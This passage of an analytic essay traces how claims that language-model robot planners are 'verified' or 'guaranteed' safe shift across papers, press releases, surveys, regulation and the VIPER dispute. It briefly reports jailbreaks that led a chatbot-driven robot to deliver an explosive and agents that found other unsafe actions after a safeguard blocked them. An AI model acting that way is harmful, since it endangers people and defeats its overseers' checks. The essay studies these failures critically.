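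These results apply only partly to robots. They show that the word "verified" doesn't automatically increase trust, and that some people extend a claim about one component to the whole product. Someone who did this with a robot would assume that a check of its plans also covers its camera and arm. But neither product in these studies can physically injure anyone, and the investors were risking imaginary money. Neither study examined what harm people thought the verification had ruled out.

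### An experiment on the wording

In a direct test, researchers would describe one result in different words and ask readers what could still go wrong. Each participant would read a short text about a robot that brings drinks to people in a care home. The text would be the same for everyone except for the sentence about safety, whose wording would be chosen at random for each participant.

| Version | Sentence about safety |
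|---|---|
| No claim | None |
| Proof | "The robot is provably safe." |
| Verification | "The robot's plans are formally verified." |
| Guarantee | "The robot is guaranteed to follow its safety rules." |
| Plain description | "A program checks that each plan follows five written rules." |
| Plain description with limits | The same sentence, followed by "It does not check the camera, the arm's movements or whether the rules cover every danger." |

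All the claims refer to the same check. "Certified" is left out because it would mean something different, approval by an outside body. The two plain versions separate the effect of simpler words from the effect of stating the limits.

The participants would be members of the public, care-home staff and robotics engineers, with the versions assigned separately within each group. They would answer four questions in this order:

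1. What could still go wrong with this robot? Participants answer in their own words, before any list can give them ideas. Two people who don't know which version a participant read then sort the answers by cause, such as a missing rule, a camera error or a bad movement.
2. Which of these events could still happen? The list includes the arm hitting someone, a resident getting scalded after a correct delivery, and a plan that breaks one of the five rules. Because the check does exclude the last event, a participant who distrusts everything won't get a perfect score. Participants also state how confident they are in each answer.
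3. If 1,000 of these robots worked for a year, how many would injure someone?
4. Would you let the robot bring hot drinks to a resident with no staff in the room?

The main comparison would be between readers of "provably safe" and readers of the plain description without limits, measuring the share in each group who think that at least one of the listed injuries can't happen. If 30 percent of readers made this mistake with one version and 20 percent with the other, about 290 readers per version would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Testing all six versions would take about 1,750 members of the public. Engineers are harder to recruit, so they could read only the two versions in the main comparison. Paying for correct answers to the second question, as Siu and colleagues did in their game, would give people a reason to read carefully.

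If "provably safe" produced more such mistakes than the plain description, the wording would be misleading. If both produced many, replacing the words would not be enough. The version with limits would then show whether an extra sentence helps. The confidence ratings would show whether "verified" makes readers surer of their answers without making them more accurate, which the robo-advisor study suggests but did not test. A second round could use sentences from real press releases.

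## Press releases and news: how the claims change in retelling

People outside robotics seldom read the papers. They read university press releases, or news stories based on those releases. Readers can trace a safety claim through these retellings by comparing the result, success rate and conditions in each one with those in the paper.

### KnowNo: a guarantee without its conditions

KnowNo is a planner that asks a person for help when more than one action seems right. In the paper's abstract, Ren and colleagues offer "statistical guarantees on task completion". The conditions for these guarantees, such as successful execution and faithful human help, are in the limitations section at the end.

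Princeton's release, *How do you make a robot smarter?*, came out in late November 2023, three weeks after the conference talk. The press office opens by presenting requests for help as essential to making robots "safer and more efficient". The paper's abstract doesn't mention safety, and the experiments measured correct plans, completed tasks and requests for help, not accidents. In the release, "guaranteed" appears once, in the phrase "a user-specified guaranteed success rate". Elsewhere the press office calls the same setting "a target degree of success", which is more cautious, since a robot can miss a target.

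The release also includes an example that isn't in the experiments, in which a user sets a much lower error tolerance for a surgical robot than for a robot cleaning a living room. This is a fair way to explain an adjustable setting, but the setting would protect a patient less than a reader might think, because it limits how often the robot chooses wrongly, not how often an instrument slips. In their main simulation, with coloured blocks and bowls, Ren and colleagues varied the permitted error rate from 25 percent down to 1 percent. Even at 1 percent, a surgical robot could fail to choose correctly in one task out of a hundred.

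In May 2024, Princeton's engineering school posted a shortened version, *How do you make a robot smarter?* It omits the phrase with "guaranteed" and the whole account of the tests, in which real robots sorted toy food and tidied an office kitchen, but still mentions the surgical robot and living rooms.

Trade outlets made their own changes. Tech Briefs reprinted most of the full release but left out the opening line about safer robots. Rocking Robots replaced "guaranteed" with "desired" and added that the method "proved effective", without giving a figure. Labroots' *Teaching Robots to Ask for Help* (2023) left out both the guarantee and the surgical robot, but its headline called the work "A Breakthrough in Enhancing Safety and Efficiency".

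| Text | Wording for the success level | Conditions of the guarantee | Surgical robot | Tests described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, abstract | "statistical guarantees on task completion" | No | No | Briefly |
| Ren and colleagues, limitations | "task completion guarantee" | Yes | No | No |
| Princeton's full release | "guaranteed success rate" and "target degree of success" | No | Yes | Yes |
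| Princeton Engineering, shortened version | "target degree of success" | No | Yes | No |
| Tech Briefs | Same as the full release | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rocking Robots | "desired success rates" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Labroots | "the level of success that the user wants" | No | No | Yes |

None of these texts gives a success rate, although the paper gives both a target (85 percent) and a result (76 percent of tasks completed) for the kitchen. The abstract had already omitted the conditions before the press office wrote its release.

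A press release can include the rate. Three years earlier, Princeton Engineering (2020) described a drone project by Anirudha Majumdar, who later became the KnowNo paper's senior author. The drone flew down a 60-foot corridor obstructed by cardboard cylinders. The release gave both the guaranteed success rate, 88.4 percent, and the test result, which was that the drone avoided the obstacles in 18 of 20 trials. Readers can use these figures to check that 20 trials are too few to confirm the guarantee, since 18 successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 68 to 99 percent.

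### PRoC3S: "verifiably safe" without a guarantee

*Trust the PRoC3S* (Curtis, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), the paper on a planner from MIT, offers no guarantee, so a press office would have none to simplify. In PRoC3S, GPT-4 writes a short program that leaves some numbers open, such as exactly where to put a block. A second program tries up to 1,000 sets of numbers, or 10,000 for drawing tasks. It runs the resulting plans in a physics simulator and rejects any in which the arm can't reach, hits something, loses its grip or leaves an object unstable. If no plan passes, GPT-4 gets a summary of the most common problems and writes a new program.

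Curtis and colleagues write in their limitations section that the framework "guarantees neither soundness nor completeness nor optimality". A sound planner returns only plans that work, and a complete one finds a plan whenever one exists. On a real robot arm, 14 of 20 runs succeeded. In one run, the planner found no plan in time. The other 19 runs produced plans that passed the check in the simulator, but five of those plans, about a quarter, failed on the real arm. Three of the failures were failed grasps and two were collisions, one of them of the arm with itself.

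MIT EECS's December 2024 release, *Teaching a robot its limits, to complete open-ended tasks safely*, says that a simulator checks each plan "to ensure it's safe and realistic", and a photo caption says the check ensures that the plan "will work in the real world". The release leaves out the sentence about guarantees. It accurately reports the simulation results, in which PRoC3S drew stars and letters correctly eight times out of ten. For the real arm, it lists the tasks but gives no success rate. One of those tasks, moving all the objects near the centre of a table, worked in two of five runs.

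The strongest wording in the release comes from Eric Rosen, a researcher at The AI Institute, who says that PRoC3S uses techniques that reason about the world "to ensure verifiably safe and correct actions". The system verifies only that a simulated plan breaks none of the listed constraints. The release says Rosen "isn't involved in the research" and, at the end of the next paragraph, lists The AI Institute among the funders, but it doesn't connect the two.

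The researchers went further in a video, which Tech Briefs' *You CAN Teach a Robot New Tricks* reproduces with a transcript. One of them says that people can now give a robot "an arbitrary goal" in any surroundings they like, and that it will work there "in a safe manner". But the real experiments took place at a table, and the planner needed a complete description of the scene and a worked example of a related task. The speaker ends the sentence with the condition that the robot satisfies the constraints "that the human set forth beforehand". An engineer would understand this as a claim about a specification, but other viewers may not.

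By contrast, another MIT page, *Teaching robots their limits*, closely follows the paper's abstract and describes plans that "avoid violations" of physical constraints.

### Brown: verification gives way to understanding

Lang2LTL, from Brown University, translates directions into linear temporal logic. In *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023) say they use this logic because its meaning is unambiguous and it helps with "verifying the satisfaction of temporal constraints".

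Brown University (2023) presented the work as progress in communication. Its press release opens with a robot dog that is told to visit a wooden desk exactly twice, but not before the bookshelf, and does so. Stefanie Tellex, the senior author, calls the system one of the most powerful ever released for understanding route directions. The press office emphasized what the robot understands and said little or nothing about verification. Wessling (2023), in *Brown researchers simplify human-to-robot communication with large language models*, likewise described the system as software that turns plain instructions into behaviour.

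Seven weeks before that release, Tellex and two other members of the Lang2LTL team had posted the first version of the Safety Chip paper. In it, Yang and colleagues offer "verifiable guarantees" and later report a 100 percent safety rate. The paper seems to have had no university press release or news coverage. If so, the 100 percent figure, one of the most quotable in this field, never reached the general public.

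### Penn: a release that lowers expectations

Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) published *Beyond alignment*, a perspective (an article that argues for a position), in the journal *Science Robotics* in April 2026. They argue that people can trick AI-enabled robots into unsafe actions, and that such robots therefore need several layers of protection that take context into account. Robey and Ravichandran had also worked on RoboGuard, itself a guardrail.

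In a release carried on its robotics laboratory's site as *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (GRASP Lab, 2026), Penn Engineering does not promise that any robot is safe. "Safety can't rest on a single guardrail at the end," says Hamed Hassani, a co-author. The researchers recommend three defences: explicit rules in the model's instructions, checks at several stages, and training data that includes information about safety. The hot coffee for the three-year-old illustrates Ravichandran's point that "even reasonable instructions can lead to harm".

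This doesn't show that Penn's press office is more careful than Princeton's or MIT's. The article is a warning, so stressing danger in the release also promotes the article. A release about RoboGuard would be a better comparison, because the press office could advertise a low failure rate and omit the conditions.

The warning also changed in retelling. Scheffler's short version for Penn's news site kept the statement that alignment efforts are "falling dangerously short" in robots but left out the three defences and Hassani's remark. Clarence Oxford (2026), in *AI Safety Guardrails Built For Chatbots Fail To Protect Humans From Robots*, kept both. But Oxford calls chatbot safeguards "fundamentally inadequate", while a co-author quoted in the release calls them "simply not sufficient". The headline could also suggest that robots have hurt people. The case behind it comes from research on attacks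 in which instructions written as film dialogue led a chatbot to have a robot deliver an explosive device.

### How health researchers measured exaggeration

No comparable count of exaggeration seems to exist for robotics, but there are several for health research. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, collected 462 releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. They matched each release with its paper and with any national news coverage, 668 stories in all, and looked for three kinds of exaggeration:

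- advice to readers that was more direct than the paper's advice
- a claim about causes when the study had found only a correlation
- a conclusion about people when the study had used animals, cells or simulations.

Causal claims were rated on a seven-point scale, with "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" near the bottom and "drinking wine increases cancer risk" at the top. A release counted as exaggerated if its main claim ranked higher on the scale than the paper's.

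In *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (2019), Bratton, Adams and colleagues repeated the study with 348 releases from the same universities in 2014 and 2015. This time two people coded every text.

| Kind of exaggeration | Exaggerated releases, 2011 | Exaggerated releases, 2014–15 | Exaggerated news after an exaggerated / unexaggerated release, 2011 | The same, 2014–15 |
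|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 51% | 58% / 17% | 49% / 60% |
| Causes | 33% | 27% | 81% / 18% | 82% / 16% |
| Conclusions about people | 36% | 21% | 86% / 10% | 72% / 9% |

The news mostly followed the release in its claims about causes and its conclusions about people. Both studies are observational, so they can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. A researcher may overstate a finding to both the press office and reporters, as the PRoC3S video suggests. However, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, found a broadly similar pattern for releases from journals, and a Dutch team found a strong link in 129 university releases.

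The second study did not replicate the link between exaggerated advice in press releases and exaggerated advice in news, and Bratton and colleagues suspect that their definition of exaggeration is the reason. If a paper links chocolate to a lower risk of disease and the press office adds a warning not to eat too much of it, the warning counts as exaggerated advice under their definition. A study of robot press releases could make the same mistake if it counted every departure from the paper as exaggeration, including added cautions.

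In Britain, exaggerated press releases didn't clearly get more coverage. In 2011, 57 percent of releases with exaggerated causal claims led to at least one news story, compared with 50 percent of the others, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In 2014 and 2015, the figures were 57 percent for exaggerated releases and 56 percent for the others. The Dutch team, however, found that exaggerated releases were about 1.5 times as likely to get coverage. Caveats were rare, but Sumner and colleagues found no sign that they reduced coverage. Of the releases that made causal claims, 69 percent of those with a caveat got coverage, compared with 51 percent of those without one, though the samples were small. If the same is true of robotics, Princeton could have included KnowNo's conditions without losing coverage.

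Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, report that causal overstatements in press releases became less common after the first study.

These studies use the paper as the baseline, but papers exaggerate too. *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news* cites an analysis of the 50 health articles shared most online, in which reviewers found that 34 percent of the underlying studies overstated the evidence for causation. The KnowNo abstract has a similar problem with "task completion", which a comparison that uses the abstract as its baseline would miss.

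### Thirteen retellings of four projects

The releases, articles and video about the four university projects total 13 retellings. The count below comes from comparing each one with its source text.

| Change in what readers are told to expect from the robot | Retellings |
|---|---|
| Stronger | Princeton's full release, MIT EECS, the MIT video |
| Weaker | Brown University, Tech Briefs' reprint |
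| Stronger in one respect, weaker in another | Princeton Engineering's shortened version, Rocking Robots, Labroots |
| About the same | The other MIT page, Wessling |
| No assurance to begin with | GRASP Lab, Scheffler, Oxford |

Someone else might sort some of these differently, particularly the mixed ones. The sample is also far too small to give a rate for robotics. Two of the four universities' main releases strengthened the claim, but even if these four were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 7 to 93 percent. Sumner and colleagues needed 182 releases to place their figure for causal claims between 26 and 40 percent, and there may not be that many releases about language-model planners with formal guarantees.

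The health studies' scale would also miss much of what changed in the robot releases. Princeton's press office hardly changed the wording of the guarantee, and MIT's reported the university's simulation results correctly. But the releases left out conditions and failed runs, so a study of them would have to record omissions as well as stronger verbs. It would also need to test readers, who may see no difference between a "guaranteed" and a "desired" success rate. Bratton and colleagues mention later research in which readers didn't consistently distinguish between several of the weaker steps on the causal scale.

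None of the 13 retellings contains a promise that a robot won't hurt anyone. The closest phrases are Rosen's "verifiably safe" and the researcher's "in a safe manner", and both are the words of roboticists, not reporters.

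## Reviewers, later papers and adopters: how the claims are taken up

Reviewers, other researchers and robot companies can read a paper's theorem and assumptions for themselves. If they take "verified" or "guaranteed" to mean more than the paper shows, the mistake can do more damage than a reporter's, because they decide what gets published, cited and built. Later papers are easy to compare with the work they cite, but much less is public about what reviewers object to, and almost nothing about why a company trusts a planner.

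### What reviewers have to check

The 2026 reviewer instructions for the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) require every paper to have a limitations section. Reviewers must check that it "honestly discusses assumptions and failure modes", and should treat a frank section as a sign of a careful paper, not as a weakness. They also judge whether the experiments or analysis establish the paper's claims, and should be sceptical of strong claims about the real world supported only by simulations.

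Reviewers following these instructions are more likely to catch a missing assumption than a misleading title. A paper can claim a guarantee in its abstract, list all the conditions on its last page and still pass the check on limitations, because the instructions don't require reviewers to compare the two. Reviewers' backgrounds may also matter. CoRL prefers reviewers with three first-author papers in robotics or machine learning, and its examples of suitable conferences and journals include none for formal methods or safety engineering.

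KnowNo, the planner that asks for help, passed peer review with a claim broader than its theorem. Ren and colleagues published it in CoRL's 2023 proceedings, before the current instructions took effect. The phrase "statistical guarantees on task completion" is still in the published abstract, although the theorem covers only correct plans. Either the reviewers accepted the phrase or they objected and the authors kept it.

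CoRL publishes the reviews of accepted papers and the authors' replies, so anyone could count how often reviewers question terms such as "provably safe" or "guaranteed". No one seems to have done this. The count would also be incomplete, because reviews of rejected papers stay private. If reviewers reject the papers with the most exaggerated claims, the public reviews make reviewers look less strict than they are. Many papers on checking plans never go to CoRL, which rejects work that involves no learning. Safety Chip and SELP appeared at ICRA, which keeps its reviews confidential.

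### From "potential" to "compliance"

One industrial safety claim, about IEC 61508, the standard for electronic safety functions, became stronger as successive papers repeated it. Several robotics papers call the standard "ISO 61508".

In the Safety Chip paper, Yang and colleagues describe IEC 61508 as a standard for deploying robots safely in factories, but it is much broader. Ladkin (2011), in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*, gives its scope as generally everything except avionics and medical equipment. He also explains that the standard broke with the earlier practice of finding everything that could go dangerously wrong and fixing it. Engineers instead estimate the risk and reduce it until it is acceptable. A list of LTL rules is closer to the earlier practice, since somebody names the bad outcomes and a program forbids them. The standard highly recommends formal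 methods for the most critical software, but using one doesn't make a product compliant.

Yang and colleagues cite *Programmable Logic Controllers Past Linear Temporal Logic for Monitoring Applications* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2022) as evidence that LTL could help. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) are industrial computers that read sensors and drive machinery. Mao and colleagues write rules for PLCs in a variant of LTL and turn the rules into monitors, which filter out abnormal sensor data before it reaches the controller's program and check the program's commands before they reach the machinery. They present this approach as a complement to testing and other verification. The paper's keywords include IEC 61131-3, a standard for PLCs, but neither the keywords nor the abstract mentions IEC 61508.

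Yang and colleagues call this work consistent with "ISO 61508" and say it shows LTL's "potential" for industrial robot safety. They say their own safety rules could in principle meet the standard, but they don't claim that the rules do.

*Graphormer-Guided Task Planning* (Huang, Pan and Ye, 2025) makes a stronger claim, that in industrial robotics LTL "has been adopted" for PLCs "to ensure compliance with safety standards such as ISO 61508". For this it cites a later edition of Smith and Simpson (2016), *The Safety Critical Systems Handbook*, a general guide to IEC 61508 and related standards, rather than the PLC study. It gives no page number and names no factory, product or certificate.

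Huang, Pan and Ye probably took their sentence from the Safety Chip paper. Both passages begin with the statement that LTL "has found utility", then mention its expressivity, cite several of the same papers on monitoring, and move on to PLCs and human-robot interaction. Both also give the same wrong name for the standard. Huang, Pan and Ye cite Safety Chip elsewhere, but not for this claim.

| Paper | Claim about temporal logic and safety standards | Evidence given |
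|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | Monitors improve the safety and security of PLC programs | Case studies and benchmarks |
| Yang and colleagues | The PLC work shows "potential" for industrial robot safety | The PLC study |
| Huang, Pan and Ye | LTL "has been adopted" for PLCs "to ensure compliance" | A general handbook |

Engineers do use temporal logic on PLCs. For example, researchers have used it to check the programs of critical systems at CERN, the particle physics laboratory. So the word "adopted" is defensible, but "to ensure compliance" is unsupported, because compliance depends on much more than whether a program satisfies a formula.

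### Critics who read the guarantee narrowly

Huang, Pan and Ye exaggerate LTL's standing in industry, but they don't think an LTL check makes a household safe. In their main example, a robot fetches ingredients from a refrigerator while a child approaches a hot oven. No rule mentions the child, so the LTL checker labels the plan safe. They argue for their own system on the grounds that the check covers only the listed rules. Their system represents people and objects as a network and uses a trained model to flag dangerous pairs, such as a baby and a knife.

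However, their experiment doesn't test the weakness in the example, because they handwrote LTL rules for the comparison to cover every hazard in the simulated kitchens. The LTL system therefore detected every hazard, but its responses were less reliable.

| Tasks | Hazards handled with LTL rules | Hazards handled with the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 90% | 100% |
| Intermediate | 80% | 95% |
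| Complex | 40% | 95% |

The LTL system therefore failed after it had recognised the danger, so a missing rule was not the cause. Huang, Pan and Ye argue that nobody could write rules for every hazard in a real home. This is plausible, but the table provides no evidence for it. Their own model has no formal guarantee. In a separate test, it found about 91 percent of the dangerous pairs, and about 71 percent of its alarms were false. The labels in that test were based on danger levels assigned by a language model, so the 91 percent partly measures agreement with that model rather than with the injuries that would occur.

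Obi and colleagues, who developed SafeGate, also know that a checker can miss whatever its engineers didn't think of. But they describe Safety Chip as ensuring compliance with rules "such as collision avoidance and task boundaries", so a reader who knew it only from the SafeGate paper would think it prevents collisions. None of the propositions in Safety Chip's household tests measures the distance to an obstacle. Yang and colleagues contrast their approach with research on safety in a shared physical workspace, and say that they treat safety as a matter of task planning.

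Yang and colleagues make a similar mistake in citing Greenman's group. They justify relying on experts' approval by saying the group showed that experts find it easier to verify a formula than to write one. That study didn't test approval, so their claim is an inference, and the 100 percent safety rate depends on it.

### Two surveys, two descriptions of the same field

Many researchers will learn about these systems from surveys. In *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, Huang, V B and colleagues (2026) review attacks on robots that use language models, and defences against those attacks. They write that Safety Chip and RoboGuard show how specifications "can provide verifiable safety with practical runtime impact". They also say that some of these systems keep records that enable "compliance with frameworks like ISO 61508", but they cite no certified product, and the standard is again misnamed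 (it is IEC 61508).

Huang and colleagues omit several conditions when they summarise earlier work. They report that RoboGuard cut unsafe behaviour from over 90 percent to under 2.5 percent, but leave out the condition that the formulas must match what the robot's designer means by safety. They also leave out the higher rates found when an adversary has access to RoboGuard, and don't mention that the obstacle check by Hafez's group requires the obstacles to stand still.

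The next part of the survey is more cautious. Huang and colleagues write that Safety Chip and RoboGuard enforce their rules only on "symbolic task representations", not on a robot's continuous movement. They add that researchers mostly evaluate such defences in controlled simulations, and conclude that assurance from the instruction to the physical action is incomplete. This warns readers that a verified plan can still lead to unsafe movement, but they also need to know the specific conditions each proof assumes. For example, someone choosing a robot for a busy corridor needs to know that one of the proofs assumes nobody walks through it.

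Dantas and colleagues, whose review covers software agents as well as robots, are much more sceptical. They say that no system gives "formally grounded, task-level safety guarantees" for these agents' plans. They consider monitoring during execution the most mature way to enforce rules, but say its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences.

An experiment they cite shows why the distinction matters. In simulated customer transactions, a safeguard blocked 94 percent of the agents' unsafe actions. But in most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 percent of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to continue. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax" and recommend counting only tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking a rule. The result comes from one study that didn't use a robot, and they say it needs replication.

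They also rated the evidence with GRADE, a system medical researchers use to express how certain a finding is. Seven of the field's nine main claims got the lowest rating, "Very Low", which means that further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. Each claim rests on one or two studies in narrow domains. One weakness of the review is that one person did the original screening of studies, although three authors later checked it on a repeated search and largely agreed.

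The two surveys conflict less than their wording suggests. Huang and colleagues apply "verifiable safety" to the enforcement of particular formulas, while Dantas and colleagues ask whether the whole task is safe. A planner can enforce the formulas without making the whole task safe. Both groups describe limits that make it impossible to promise that nobody will be hurt, and neither treats the guarantees as such a promise.

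### What "grounded in" a standard means

SafeGate has the closest connection to the standards for household robots. Obi and colleagues describe it as "grounded in" ISO 13482 and the more general ISO 12100. They use the standards in three ways:

- They take their definitions of safety and harm from ISO 12100.
- They adapt four categories of hazard from the two standards. A language model looks for physical, psychological and operational hazards, and for dangerous consequences of an otherwise harmless action. It does this for the task, the surroundings and the user, which makes twelve combinations.
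- They base a library of protective rules on ISO 13482. If SafeGate authorises a command, it selects the matching rules and checks the plan against them.

Obi and colleagues state in their description of the hazard categories that they "do not use or load the entire standard" and only draw inspiration from its conceptual framework. "Grounded in" therefore describes where their ideas come from. It doesn't mean that SafeGate, or a robot that uses it, conforms to either standard, or that an outside body has examined it.

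The method also differs from a risk assessment under ISO 12100, which considers the probability of harm. SafeGate's hazard report includes severity, whether the hazard is preventable and the model's confidence, but not the likelihood of injury. If the system finds a hazard that the library doesn't cover, it stops and prompts the user to create a new rule. Stopping is sensible, but it leaves the user, such as a parent who wants coffee delivered, with work that ISO 12100 assigns to the machine's designer.

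The test results don't fill this gap. SafeGate authorised no unsafe commands in its benchmark. Obi and colleagues also included commands that were too ambiguous to judge, for which the right response was to ask for the missing information. SafeGate did so in only 28 percent of these cases, compared with 91 percent for GPT-4o with a simple prompt. But GPT-4o also questioned nearly half of the safe commands, so it would be tiresome to use. The researchers report only qualitative results for the tests on a real robot. An assessor judging a product would need numbers, as well as evidence about its motors, battery and emergency stop, which SafeGate doesn't address.

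### Little sign of adoption

No robot maker, integrator or public buyer appears to have said publicly that it relied on one of these guarantees when it put a robot into use, and no standards committee appears to have said that it relied on one either. The documented users are mostly other researchers, such as Obi's group, which ran RoboGuard and SELP as comparison systems in its tests.

This is weak evidence that companies ignore the papers, since manufacturers seldom publish their risk assessments and an engineer could copy a planner's design without telling anyone. But it does mean that no public case shows someone getting hurt because a buyer misunderstood "provably safe". The concern that adopters will misunderstand the term is a prediction, and some of the papers give grounds for it. Yang and colleagues introduce their system with examples of robots that look after elderly people in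 a nursing home and deliver drugs in a hospital. They ask "is this robot safe?" and describe the ideal answer as a "safety chip" that can be plugged into existing robots. A nursing home manager could easily read this as describing a finished product.

### What a seller needs behind a safety claim

A company that sells a robot has legal duties that the author of a research paper doesn't have. In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. Before selling a machine, the manufacturer must assess its risks, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and design the machine to remove or reduce them. It must then compile technical documentation, complete a conformity assessment, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark.

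A proof about a planner could go into that documentation, but it would cover only part of what the manufacturer must show. If a manufacturer follows a standard that the EU has officially listed for the regulation, authorities presume that the machine meets the requirements the standard covers. Drawing inspiration from a standard doesn't create this presumption.

The regulation also requires an independent body to assess certain machine-learning safety functions whose behaviour can evolve. A language model that only plans errands would normally fall outside this category if a separate, conventional system stops the robot near people. If the language model controlled when the robot had to stop, the manufacturer would have to consider whether the requirement applies.

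The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising. Its substantiation policy requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before publishing it. How much evidence the company needs depends partly on the harm a false claim could do. If the advertisement refers to a particular kind of evidence, such as a proof or a test, the company must have that evidence. A seller who advertised a robot as "formally verified" would therefore need a verification result.

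Having the result might not be enough, because the FTC also considers how reasonable consumers understand an advertisement. If it has two reasonable interpretations and one is false, the seller is responsible for the false one. The FTC judges claims aimed at specialists by how a reasonable member of that group would understand them, so "provably safe" could be acceptable in a brochure for formal-methods engineers and deceptive in one for parents. Lawyers often try to establish how people understand a claim with consumer surveys. An experiment on the wording would produce the same kind of evidence about whether parents take "provably safe" as a promise that the robot won't hurt anyone.

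### VIPER: a lawsuit over the word "proved"

A dispute over a computer chip nearly brought the meaning of "proved" before a British court. In the 1980s, the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a laboratory of Britain's Ministry of Defence, developed a microprocessor called VIPER (Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability) for systems in which a failure could kill people. The claim that mathematicians had proved its design correct set it apart from other chips on the market.

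The design consisted of four descriptions, each more detailed than the one before:

1. A specification stated what each instruction should do to the processor's memory and registers.
2. A second model set out the steps the processor goes through to carry out an instruction.
3. A block model showed the main components and how they work together.
4. A circuit description gave the logic gates from which manufacturers would build the chip.

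To prove the design correct, researchers had to show that each description agreed with the one above it. Avra Cohn, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, used a theorem-proving program to show that the second description agreed with the specification. She then did much of the proof for the block model but didn't complete it. For the circuit, the laboratory relied mainly on a program that checked small parts of it exhaustively.

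Cohn herself warned against overstating the result, because a proof relates one description to another and can't cover a physical chip or establish that the specification expresses what its users need. She also warned that it could be catastrophic if people took claims of verification to mean that the design could not fail. Two American specialists, Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt, reviewed the work for NASA and concluded that the formal verification was only partial.

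Charter Technologies, a small English company, had licensed VIPER technology from the ministry and was trying to sell it. In January 1991 it sued the ministry in the High Court for damages, alleging among other things that nobody had proved that the design matched its specification. The ministry contested this. The two sides largely agreed about which checks the researchers had carried out, but they disagreed about whether those checks amounted to a proof. The case didn't depend on a fault in the chip.

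Charter went out of business before the court could hear the case, so no judge ruled on what "proved" meant.

In the VIPER case, the company complained that part of the proof was missing, not that the chip had injured anyone. The buyer of a language-model-directed robot could instead have a complete proof that the robot obeys a formula, but the formula might leave out the danger. A court would then have to decide whether the seller had promised that the robot would obey the formula or that it would be safe in the home, and the VIPER case does not answer that question.

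## Arguments over the words, and more exact wording

Computer scientists were arguing about what "verified" means before the VIPER dispute reached the High Court. Defenders of the usual terms say that every proof is relative to a specification and a model, and that experts know this. Critics say that words like "guaranteed" imply something about physical machines that no proof can establish.

### The case for "guaranteed"

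Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Singapore Consensus*, set out research priorities for AI safety that more than 100 people from 11 countries had discussed at a conference. They write that formal verification "provides a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions". A specialist would understand this to mean that the guarantee holds only under those assumptions. They also define validation separately from verification and say that current methods can't give strong assurances about the most advanced AI systems.

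Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to base AI safety on guarantees of this kind. Their approach has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which provides a proof or a bound showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

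They also show how to allow for errors in the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and someone has proved that the system meets its specification for n steps in the model. The system then meets it in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If a household robot makes ten decisions a second and its world model is wrong at no more than one step in a million, the proof guarantees a 99.94 percent chance of meeting the specification for one minute, but only about 75 percent for an eight-hour day, or 288,000 steps. The true chance is probably higher, because many modelling errors would have no effect on the specification, but the proof can't show that.

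A conditional guarantee is still useful because it excludes a whole class of errors, including ones no tester has thought of. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release. If a program enforces the rule about the coffee lid, no wording of the command can produce a plan that breaks it. An engineer investigating a spill could then rule out the planner and start with the lid detector.

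This defence works best for readers who supply the missing conditions themselves, and not all specialists do. Huang and colleagues, for example, left RoboGuard's conditions out of their survey.

The word "safe" also has several meanings. In formal methods, safety means that something bad never happens, while the ISO meaning concerns the risk of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues say in a footnote that they use "safety" for "the most important specifications of correct behaviour", which differs from both. Their definition of "guaranteed safe" also allows risk estimates that become reliable only as computing time grows without limit, so a system could qualify while its current estimate is too low.

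One of their examples is a household robot whose specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans". The world model they outline for it covers home layouts, household tasks and the robot's own constraints, but not people. Their self-driving car example does include models of people. The household example is only a few lines long, but by their definition the world model has to cover every effect relevant to the specification, so this robot's model would have to cover how people behave, including what a three-year-old does with a hot drink.

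### Fetzer's objection

In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that the term "program verification" is ambiguous. Mathematicians can prove things about an algorithm because it is an abstract structure, but deduction alone can't establish how a physical system, such as a computer running a program, will behave. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

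His main target was the computer scientist Tony Hoare. Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, quotes Hoare's view that "all the consequences of executing" a program can in principle be deduced from its text. Taken literally, this would mean that one could deduce from the text of a robot's program whether its brakes will wear out.

In *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), Ardis, Basili and eight others called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They said that nobody in the field was aiming for an absolute guarantee and that Fetzer had cited nobody who claimed one. In a response printed below their letter, Fetzer said that Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra had made such claims in works he cited. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but can't be applied to physical systems, from relative verification, which can be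 applied to them but isn't conclusive. He also denied having called verification useless and said that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance.

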